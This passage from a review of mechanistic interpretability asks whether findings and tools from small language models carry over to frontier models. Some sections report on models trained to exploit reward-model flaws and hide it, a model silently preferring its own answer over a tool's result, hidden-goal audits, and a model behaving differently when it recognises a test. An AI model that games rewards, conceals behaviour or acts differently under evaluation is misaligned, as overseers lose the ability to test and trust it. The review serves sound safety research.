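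| Pythia-160M (160 million) | 36,864 | About 460 | 1.3% |

The few neurons that recur, called universal neurons, tend to be readable. Many fire on one word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a universal neuron fires on the letter and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, to negation or plurals, or to topics such as places in Canada. Universal neurons also stay off most of the time and occasionally fire strongly, as expected of monosemantic neurons.

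Gurnee and colleagues say larger models may have fewer universal neurons, which would fit the lower explanation scores that Bills and colleagues reported for larger models. The table gives little support for this. Pythia-160M has the same number of neurons as GPT-2 small but less than a third as many universal ones, so something other than size must matter. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open because answering it would require several large models trained from different seeds.

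The study did not match neurons between small and large models, but matching should be easiest between models that differ only in their seed. If 95% or more of neurons have no close counterpart in a model of the same size trained on the same text, we can't expect to translate a small model into a large one neuron by neuron. Features may still recur, spread differently over each model's neurons.

One pattern in the neurons' weights holds across model sizes. Some neurons raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, and others lower it. In GPT-2 medium, the first kind becomes more common from about halfway through the layers, and the second kind outnumbers it at the very end. Largely the same pattern appears in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This similarity doesn't match individual neurons in one model to counterparts in another.

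In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and over 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. They matched the models in pairs instead of averaging over all of them, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

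They also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had little effect. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of the neurons in GPT-2 small are nearly useless, which is hard to believe of a model that performs well. The result needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that the recurring neurons are the important ones.

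### Where larger models differ

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) makes the clearest claim that a mechanism changes with size. The study tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on completing simple facts, such as the capital of France. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer cut the accuracy of the two larger models by 97% and 93%, but that of the smallest by only 36%. The smallest model's most important head was four layers after the first. On the indirect-object task, the most important head was in the last layer of the smallest model and in the first layer of the other two. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

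The larger models clearly depend more on their first layer, but this may have little to do with factual recall. The first layer was the most important for both tasks, although recalling a capital and keeping track of two names are quite different. It may prepare the input for all the later layers, in which case removing it would break almost any task. The paper also gives two different figures, one and eight, for how many heads must be removed to break factual recall in the smallest model.

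Venkatesh mainly argues that architecture matters more than size. In one test, the models had to continue repeated random sequences, a task that induction heads perform. Doing 80% of the possible damage to performance required disabling 22 heads in Pythia-1.4B and 28 in Pythia-6.9B, but only six in Qwen2.5-1.5B and six in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5, groups of heads share their keys and values, which may concentrate the work in fewer heads. But the two families were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't establish that architecture caused the difference. The test may also be unreliable for the smallest models, because it found no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M, where Tigges and colleagues found induction heads.

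If architecture does matter this much, findings from GPT-2 and Pythia may be a poor guide to frontier models, most of which, according to Venkatesh, share keys and values in a similar way. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that models of about one billion parameters with different architectures use different circuits for the same tasks. The paper argues that if this also holds above 70 billion parameters, a circuit found in one company's model wouldn't carry over to another's, and each would need its own analysis. This is conjecture because the experiments stop at about one billion parameters. The paper also suggests that broader regularities could still hold, such as models of one type all building their circuits on heads that attend to the previous token.

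Size seems to matter more for how much a model shares between languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size the company hasn't published, as in a smaller model. When researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages. These activated a shared feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

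Someone who studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how much languages share features, but would still have seen the sharing. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that even models with GPT-2's design develop features common to several languages. This also happened when the training text was an equal mixture of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, so it doesn't depend on English being dominant. Some circuits, such as those for words like "the", remained largely separate for each language. The difference between smaller and larger models therefore looks like one of degree. The exact difference is uncertain because the features come from separate networks trained to describe each model, and those networks can differ in quality.

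*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper difference between two English–French models with one and eight billion parameters. The developers had trained both models to switch language when a prompt ends with either of two three-word phrases in mock Latin, one for French and the other for German. The researchers trained SAEs on each model and looked for features that respond to these phrases. Some of the features they found in the larger model responded to both phrases, while every feature they found in the smaller model responded to only one.

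Earlier work on the same model family, which Antoun and colleagues build on, found that at one, eight and 24 billion parameters, the phrases take over parts the model already uses for ordinary French or German. So the small model is a good guide to the general method, but a list of its trigger features would give the wrong idea of how the larger model recognises the two phrases.

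## Do methods developed on small models work on large ones?

A small model can be a good place to develop tools even if it is a poor guide to how a larger model works. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on recorded activations from a one-layer model, and one entry in the resulting dictionary was a direction for Arabic script. Nobody expects the same direction to represent Arabic in another model, but anyone with access to a larger model's activations can try the same method there.

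A method that runs on a large model may still recover only a small share of what the model represents, or perform worse than a simpler tool that nobody tried on the small model.

### Sparse autoencoders on production models

Eight months after the one-layer study, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic hasn't published. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. Each SAE learned to minimise

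‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where x is the model's activation vector, x̂ is the reconstruction, and fᵢ and dᵢ are the strength and direction of entry *i*, as before. The first term penalises errors, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises activity. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token.

Many of the entries are readable. One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. When the researchers held this entry's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other entries respond to flattery, deception or bugs in code.

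In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, who later developed the weight-sparse models, trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4. They replaced the penalty on activity with a fixed limit, keeping only the SAE's *k* largest entries on each token, much as the Sparse Transformer does with its neurons.

| Model | Dictionary entries | What the reconstruction lost |
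|---|---|---|
| One-layer model, about 200,000 parameters | 4,096 | 21% of the MLP block's contribution to prediction |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, size unpublished | 1 million to 34 million | Up to 35% of the variation in the activations |
| GPT-4, size unpublished | 16 million | About as much accuracy as training with a tenth of the computation |

These losses are on different scales, so the table can't show whether reconstruction gets worse with model size. The GPT-4 loss is still serious. When the SAE's output replaced the real activations at a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. An explanation based only on the SAE's features would therefore describe a much weaker model than GPT-4.

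Much of what the dictionaries miss seems to be rare. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They found that a concept usually gets its own entry if it appears more than about once every *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of entries that ever fire. In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million of the 34 million entries ever fired. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working entries, more than 80 times as many as the largest one had.

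This problem did not arise in the one-layer study because the model was small enough to make a huge dictionary practical. Each dictionary entry has one vector for reading and one for writing, so the largest dictionary, with 131,072 entries for 512 neurons, had about 134 million parameters. That is about 670 times as many as the model itself has, excluding its token tables. At the same ratio, an SAE for a model with 70 billion parameters would have about 47 trillion parameters.

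Gao and colleagues also found that larger models need more dictionary entries to reach the same error, and that adding entries reduces the error more slowly in larger models. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of entries. Templeton and colleagues thought that finding every feature in every layer with their approach would take much more computation than it took to train the model.

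### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A dictionary lists what a model represents at one point but not how it gets from one representation to the next. Anthropic's researchers addressed this in two papers from 2025, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues). The second applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is also unpublished. The method has four steps:

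1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate all the model's MLP blocks. The one for Haiku has 30 million units.
2. For a single prompt, replace the blocks with the transcoder. Fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their original values, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, so that the output is exactly the same.
3. Calculate how much each active unit contributes to later units and to the output. This is simple arithmetic because, with so much held fixed, the path from one unit to the next is linear.
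4. Remove the weak links, group similar units, and test the resulting diagram by changing those units in the real model.

The correction in the second step hides how much the transcoder misses. Without that correction, the best transcoder for an 18-layer research model matched the original model's top prediction on only about half of the prompts. For Haiku, the researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when the method worked, a person needed a few hours to analyze a prompt of a few dozen words.

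Units also need more output vectors in deeper models. In a model with *L* layers, a unit writes to (*L* + 1)/2 layers on average and needs a separate output vector for each, which comes to 9.5 vectors per unit with 18 layers and 40.5 with 80. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it can't explain why a head attends to one token and not another, which is often what a researcher most wants to know.

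### Are SAEs useful?

Researchers judged SAEs on the one-layer model mainly by whether a person could read their entries. By 2025, researchers were testing whether SAEs beat simpler methods at practical tasks, and the SAEs often didn't.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers on 113 datasets using activations from models such as Gemma 2 9B (nine billion parameters). Classifiers using SAE entries had no consistent advantage over ordinary ones using the raw activations, even when training examples were scarce or some were mislabeled. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful requests. An ordinary linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was almost perfect even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, where probes based on a few SAE entries did clearly worse. The team announced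 in its report, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran another practical test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that its developers had trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. The model had also learned to hide this. An AI agent had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour, and giving it an SAE didn't reliably help. The SAE had features for individual symptoms, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

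The SAE's training text may explain this failure. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE whose training text included the documents that had taught the model about the flaws. The new SAE was trained only on general text, as it would be if nobody knew what to look for. This is another example of the problem with rare concepts, in which the SAE lacked the concept the agents needed.

Researchers at Anthropic still use SAE features to check explanations reached by other means. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, testers gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the circuit and found that the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and that it drew on this answer more strongly than on the tool's. Circuit tracing has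 therefore worked on a model that was at the frontier in 2026, though this example is one short calculation.

### How Chinchilla picks an answer

Older and cheaper methods had less trouble with size. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied three of them to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with the letters A to D. No small model would have served, because only the largest of the three Chinchilla models they tested could do the task:

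| Parameters | Correct by letter | Correct by the text of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%. The 7-billion-parameter model has learned some of the answers but can't match them to their letters. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the matching is difficult.

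They began with logit attribution, which measures how much each component contributes directly to the score of each possible token. For a component with output *f*, the contribution is

Δ = W_U f / RMS

where W_U converts the final residual stream into token scores and RMS is the size by which the model divides the stream beforehand. They subtracted the average over the four letters to isolate what favours the right one. Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks, 45 components accounted for 80% of the positive contributions.

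They then checked these 45 by activation patching. They ran the model on two questions with different right answers, copied a component's activation from the first run into the second, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the first question's answer. Copying all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance. For single components, the two methods agreed only loosely. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation.

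Using logit attribution to choose which Chinchilla components to patch saved computation. Logit attribution covers every component in one run per prompt, but patching needs a separate run for each component. GPT-2 small (about 125 million parameters) has 156 heads and MLP blocks, while Chinchilla has 5,200, and a run of Chinchilla takes roughly 560 times as much computation. Patching every component would therefore take about 19,000 times as much computation in Chinchilla as in GPT-2 small. Patching only a shortlist avoids most of this work, but the shortlist can leave out components that affect the output only through other components.

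Finally, the team looked at where the shortlisted heads attend. The most interesting, which they called correct-letter heads, attend from the last token of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's score. Earlier heads seem to find the text of the right answer and pass on which option it is.

All three methods ran on a model about 560 times the size of GPT-2 small and found the heads responsible. Working out what information those heads use was harder. The researchers compressed the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions, which kept 65% to 80% of the variation without hurting performance. In the head they plotted, the keys for the four labels formed a tetrahedron, the only arrangement in three dimensions that puts four points equally far apart. They guessed that each corner represented "first item in the list", "second item" and so on.

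If the code represents position in a list, the compressed heads should work whatever the labels are. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference. But with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The code therefore partly represents position in a list and is partly specific to the letters A to D.

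With unfamiliar labels, the queries and keys pointed in much the same directions as before but were weaker. Attention depends on their product, so a modest weakening of both can greatly reduce attention to the right label. If the right label's score exceeds each of the other three by 6, it gets 99% of the attention the four labels share. If the query and the key are both half as strong, the gap shrinks to 1.5 and the share to 60%.

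This partial failure may have little to do with size, since Friedman and colleagues saw compressed attention heads fail on new inputs in models with only two layers. The Chinchilla study leaves open whether the approach works on individual neurons in a model this large, because it treated each MLP block as one component. Lieberum and colleagues recommend splitting the blocks into neurons or groups of neurons in future work.

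### Do newer tools work better on larger models?

Small models may also make methods look worse than they are. According to this argument, readable structure becomes cleaner as models grow, and three tools from 2026 give better results on Claude than on open models with 27 billion or even 70 billion parameters. If so, a researcher who tests a new tool on a small model may abandon it too early.

**The Jacobian lens**, or J-lens, lists the words that a model is inclined to say, now or later, given its residual stream at some layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start by measuring how a small change in the stream at layer ℓ affects the final layer at the same position or a later one. They average this over many positions and prompts to get a matrix

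J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

and then read the stream as if the rest of the model were just this matrix:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

An older tool, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and treats the middle layers as if they used the same coordinates as the last one.

The J-lens can reveal steps that a model never writes down. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows the word "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

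These numbers are weak evidence that the lens improves with size. With only 50 questions, the 95% interval for the gain from Haiku to Sonnet runs from about −3 to +35 percentage points if we treat the trials as independent. There was no gain from Sonnet to Opus. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they don't know how the structure they found depends on model size, and they leave smaller models to future work.

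A forum post by a self-described beginner, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, tests the J-lens on much smaller models. It compares how well the J-lens and the logit lens recover the model's own next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). The J-lens was also worse at predicting the next few words of the text.

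But the J-lens does worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5 too. Its developers regard this as a strength, because the lens is supposed to show intermediate steps rather than the final answer. The GPT-2 test included no questions with a known intermediate step, so we can't tell from it whether the lens fails at its main purpose in small models. A fair test may be hard to design, because if a small model can't answer two-step questions in a single pass, there is no intermediate step for any lens to show.

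**Natural language autoencoders** turn an activation into a paragraph of text and back again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, V, receives an activation *h* and writes a description. The other, R, reads the description and tries to reconstruct *h*. Training minimises

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so V must write something from which R can recover the activation. The descriptions stay readable because V begins by learning to write summaries. In the auditing task where the SAE was no help, agents with this tool found the root cause even without access to the model's training data.

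Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained versions of the tool for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The Opus version did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contain known information, such as a user's occupation, but it reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two throughout training. The researchers warn against treating these results as a comparison of model sizes, because the three versions had different amounts of training. The tool is also a copy of the model it describes, so one version's descriptions could be better because that model writes better, not because its activations are cleaner. All three versions made many false claims about the text the model had read.

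This tool also takes a lot of compute on large models. For Gemma 3 27B (27 billion parameters), the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens. By contrast, applying the J-lens takes only one matrix multiplication per layer before the usual output step.

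**Introspection adapters** provide the best evidence that a tool can work better on larger models. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes every version describe its habit when asked. They tested whether the adapter also works on versions not used to train it.

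One study tested adapters that get models to report their own habits. It compared Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters, using the same kinds of habits and the same training method. Accuracy on habits not seen in training rose from 37.7% in the smallest model to 77.3% in the largest. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. These results are not evidence about Claude, because the main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. The adapters also often report habits that a model doesn't have.

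Larger models may do better because they are better at putting their habits into words, which the adapter relies on, and not because their internal structure is easier to read. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the simplest kind of adapter, applied to just one layer, reached 69% of the full adapter's performance. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already has the information and needs only a little help to express it. The smallest model may contain the same information but be worse at expressing it. In either case, researchers who tested only the 0.6-billion-parameter model would have seen only half the accuracy that the method reaches at 14 billion.

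## When can a small model stand in for a frontier model?

Whether a small model can stand in for a frontier model depends on what a researcher wants to conclude, because some findings from small models hold in larger ones and others don't. At least five kinds of conclusion are common, and each needs its own assumption.

| Conclusion | Example | What it assumes | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
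| Something is possible | A transformer can close a string with a circuit of 9 edges | Neither the small size nor the simple training text was essential | More varied text leaves no room for such a tidy circuit |
| A method works | A tool finds circuits that people built into a model | The test model poses the same difficulties as the real one | The built-in circuit is tidier than anything training produces |
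| A mechanism is worth looking for | Larger models may also count brackets by averaging | The larger model works in a similar way, and a test can tell | Researchers find the mechanism they expect and miss another beside it |
| A quantity will reach some value | Circuits will keep shrinking as sparse models widen | The trend keeps its shape | A new ability appears between the sizes measured and the size that matters |
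| Something is absent | The model has no circuit for deception | The small model has every relevant mechanism of the large one | The small model can't deceive anyone in the first place |

### What one small model can prove

One example is enough to show that something is possible. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares his team's sparse circuits with the 2022 explanation of how GPT-2 small (about 125 million parameters) does the indirect-object task. That explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total, and left out the MLP blocks. Gao writes that the sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He accepts that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models instead of explaining an existing one.

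This is good evidence that a transformer can do simple tasks with parts a person can follow, but much weaker evidence that one could build a whole model from such parts. Gao writes that randomly selected neurons and connections are "generally not nearly as interpretable" as those in the circuits. Drori found that pruning can produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use, and in those cases even the claim about simple tasks fails.

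Small models can also disprove general claims. It is tempting to assume that a model which writes like a person also works like one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue against this, partly with the example of a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as on a clock where 8 + 9 is 5. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network treated each number as an angle on a circle and combined the angles with identities such as

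cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. A counterexample in a network of any size refutes a claim about all networks, so the example doesn't need support from a larger model.

### Testing a tool where the answer is known

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) tested a circuit-finding method on two transformers whose circuits they already knew, because a program called Tracr had compiled the models from written instructions. The method recovered both circuits perfectly. The team then used it on Code Llama 13B, which has over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, to study behaviour that appears only in large models. Nobody knows the true circuit in Code Llama, so only the compiled models allow the method to be checked against a known answer.

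A method that can't handle superposition could get a perfect score on this kind of test and still fail on a trained model. Tracr normally gives each variable in a program its own dimensions, so a compiled model has no superposition.

Researchers can also build a known answer into a larger model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and other teams tried to find it. A small fraction of the documents in the teams' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some solutions "amounted to a fancy semantic search". DeepMind's team admired the exercise but doubted that such solutions would work on a real hidden goal.

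### The case for an interpretable GPT-3

Gao and colleagues accept that their method can't fully explain a frontier model. They hope instead to train a series of "interpretable model organisms up to the capability level of GPT-3", OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters. A model organism, as in biology, is a simpler system that researchers study in place of the one they care about. The team thinks the same circuit patterns, or "universal circuit motifs", may recur in sparse and dense models of different sizes. If so, researchers could learn from the sparse models which patterns to look for in a frontier model. In the forum post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao adds that fully interpreting a GPT-3-level model could greatly help develop a general theory of cognition.

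In a later post, Gao suggests working up in steps from a model as capable as GPT-1 (117 million parameters). "If we had the interpretable GPT-1, studying it would teach us a lot", he writes, about how to make an interpretable GPT-2 (1.5 billion). Patterns that recur in the first model might also reduce the computation needed for the next. The method would have to become more efficient, because training an interpretable GPT-3 would currently take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary one. One commenter would start with even simpler models, fully understanding those with one layer before moving on to two and then four.

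The team offers little evidence that sparse and dense models share circuit patterns. It consists of the finding that largely the same tokens are hard for both, which Gao and colleagues themselves call "preliminary evidence that sparse and dense models behave somewhat similarly". A simple calculation shows why this can't establish much. Suppose that a model's loss on a token is *d* + *e*, where *d* is how unpredictable the token is for any model and *e* is the model's own error. If two equally good models make unrelated errors, the correlation between their losses is

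Var(d) / (Var(d) + Var(e))

If the text accounts for 80% of the variation, the correlation is 0.8 even if the models share no mechanism. The sparse and dense models agree about as well as two dense models trained from different seeds, as we would expect if the text produced nearly all the agreement in both cases. A better test would first remove the difficulty shared with a very different predictor, such as a table of word-pair frequencies, and then check whether the models' remaining errors match.

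The comparison also doesn't address size, the other half of the hypothesis. Better evidence on size comes from Tigges and colleagues, who found that Pythia models of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters share a method for one task. All of those models are dense, and none is close to the frontier.

Weak evidence is less of a problem for a hypothesis than for the other conclusions, because researchers can test the hypothesis in the large model. But the explanation of the small model may be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey, gives the example of networks trained on group operations, a family of problems that includes clock addition. Researchers proposed an explanation in 2023, and others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed an alternative. In 2025 a third team found both incomplete and offered a broader account. Anyone searching a large model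 for the 2023 algorithm would have been looking for only part of the mechanism.

### Forecasts and larger circuits

In its announcement, OpenAI describes the results for wider sparse models as "suggesting we can build larger models that are both capable and interpretable". This is based on the trend in average circuit size across 20 simple Python tasks. The average leaves out the circuits for harder tasks that a more capable model can also do. The circuits for the simple tasks could therefore keep shrinking while the model as a whole became harder to explain.

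Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised this problem in a comment on the post announcing *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. He asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for the high-level goals and principles behind a model's important decisions. Those circuits would presumably involve "a lot more than just two neurons and two attention channels".

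Gao and colleagues concede much of this. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect complex behaviour in capable models to involve extremely large and complicated circuits, which people may need automated tools to understand. More pessimistically, they write that capable models may do complex tasks "in ways that fundamentally defy simple description".

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott defend the pessimistic view in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have made the model itself far smaller. This is a good argument against a short explanation of an entire model, but it doesn't rule out a short explanation of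 one behaviour. The string-closing circuit, for example, is a tiny part of its model. Kokotajlo's question is harder to answer with a short explanation, because a model's goals may draw on much more of the network than closing a string does.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that simplified explanations leave out the rare cases where much of the danger lies. This can happen, but a mechanistic explanation can also reveal such cases, as when researchers predicted from the list circuit that the model would fail on long lists.

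Forecasts are even riskier when an ability appears suddenly. On the multiple-choice test, extending the trend from the two smaller Chinchilla models would have predicted a score of about 27% for the 70-billion-parameter model, but it scored 68%.

### Behaviours that a small model lacks

Researchers can't find a working mechanism for an ability in a model that lacks that ability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) notes that large models have abilities that smaller versions lack, and says it is uncertain whether techniques developed on small models will transfer to frontier systems.

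Some of the missing behaviours are those safety researchers most want to understand. DeepMind's team lists signs of scheming, reward hacking and evaluation awareness among the behaviours that earlier models didn't show. Evaluation awareness means recognising a test and behaving differently because of it. Researchers had predicted it for years but saw only minor examples before 2025.

A complete account of GPT-2 small would not have helped anyone discover how evaluation awareness affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour on tests. Anthropic, which hasn't published the model's size, found no misaligned behaviour on its existing tests, but the model had become much better at noticing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

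The hardest claim to support with a small model is therefore that a frontier model lacks some mechanism. This is hard to show even by studying the frontier model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a hypothetical team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no deception circuit. If the model had one, and it was equally likely to be anywhere, the team would have a 70% chance of missing it. The survey also warns that proxies such as SAEs and transcoders may imitate a model's outputs but compute them differently. This concern is stronger for a small language model, which doesn't even produce the same outputs as the frontier model.

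When a model lacks the behaviour researchers want to study, they can sometimes train it in. For example, they have fine-tuned open models on invented documents to study evaluation awareness. But the implanted behaviour may work differently from one that arises on its own. DeepMind's team likes models designed to show one specific property, but is less enthusiastic about attempts to build a general stand-in for a misaligned future model.

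Gao and colleagues would instead explain a small part of the frontier model itself, by training a bridged sparse model only on important texts, such as those involving deception or goal-seeking. They think this could contribute to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but they don't expect it to reverse-engineer the frontier model. Gao later suggested making only part of a network sparse and confining the behaviour of interest to that part with gradient routing, which controls which parameters learn from which data.

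This plan deals with missing behaviours better than a separate small model could, because the sparse model would learn from the frontier model's own activations. But someone has to choose the texts, and if the frontier model deceives people only in situations those texts leave out, the sparse model may never learn the mechanism. This matters for a safety case about deception, which has to claim that deception is absent. A commenter on Gao's post argues more generally that being sure of any answer about a model requires knowing the whole model in detail, because one must rule out hidden structure elsewhere in it that would overturn the answer.

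### Different training and different parts

Two models that show the same behaviour may still differ in more than size. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most frontier models have different training data and architectures, and concludes that each needs its own analysis.

Many modern models have mixture-of-experts layers, but GPT-2, Pythia and the TinyStories models don't. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a layer can contain from 8 to 256 or more experts. If a router picks 8 of 256, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible selections in each layer, which gives researchers far more possible pathways to search for circuits. Activation patching is also harder to interpret than in GPT-2, because changing an activation in one layer can change which experts the later layers use. A researcher can't easily separate the effect of the activation from the effect of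 the change in experts.

Trott thinks progress will come from working out which features of a model's design lead to which mechanisms. A researcher could then judge in advance whether a finding should carry over to another model.

Some findings carry over between quite different models. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, moved three tools from one model to another: a direction for refusing requests, a direction for correct answers and a probe for sentiment. They converted one model's residual stream into the other's with a linear map fitted only on unlabelled prompts. They tried this on 110 pairs of models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested the refusal direction by adding it to the second model's activations and removing it.

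How well a tool worked in the second model depended on the prompts used to fit the map. A linear map is reliable only for directions in which those prompts vary. If cooking questions never produce variation along the refusal direction, many maps will fit the questions equally well but send that direction to different places in the second model. Armstrong and colleagues devised a score for this coverage that needs no labels. Across more than 16,000 runs, the score tracked how well the tools transferred.

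So a researcher may not have to start again with every new model. But this approach needs access to the larger model's activations, and it can transfer only what both models represent. A shared refusal direction doesn't show that the two models decide to refuse in the same way.

### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

Researchers who want to explain an entire network have to start with a small one, so the value of small models depends partly on whether explaining entire networks is a sensible goal. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues argued that reverse-engineering is necessary because models may use concepts that people don't have, which researchers can't find by searching for familiar ones. They define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. They write that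 the field still has "considerable distance to cover".

Hendrycks and Hiscott reached the opposite conclusion that May. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns rather than individual molecules or neurons, and recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons. They write of the mechanistic approach that "we should assume it will not work out", and cite the Chinchilla study as a sign that work on small models might not scale. The study only partly supports their point, because standard methods did find the heads responsible, and only the simplified account of what those heads use failed.

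DeepMind's team had pursued full reverse-engineering but changed course by late 2025. "Grand goals like near-complete reverse-engineering still feel far out of reach", the team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now prefers to pick a safety problem that current models exhibit, try the simplest methods first and measure success on a practical task. It advises against starting open-ended exploration with toy models or tiny language models such as GPT-2 small, because it is too easy to end up "studying weird quirks that will not generalise". The team thinks projects on such models can still be worthwhile but need a more convincing link to a practical goal. It also sees some progress on models designed to be interpretable, but "no signs that the techniques will become cheap enough" for frontier models.

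Gao replied within days, arguing that understanding a mechanism helps most when two explanations of a model's behavior look the same from outside, such as that it is scheming or that it isn't. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models, so he wants to know why a safety method works so that he can better predict when it will stop working. He admits that the strictest tests researchers can devise give "a score of precisely zero for all extant interp techniques", and proposes measuring progress with looser tests and tightening them over time.

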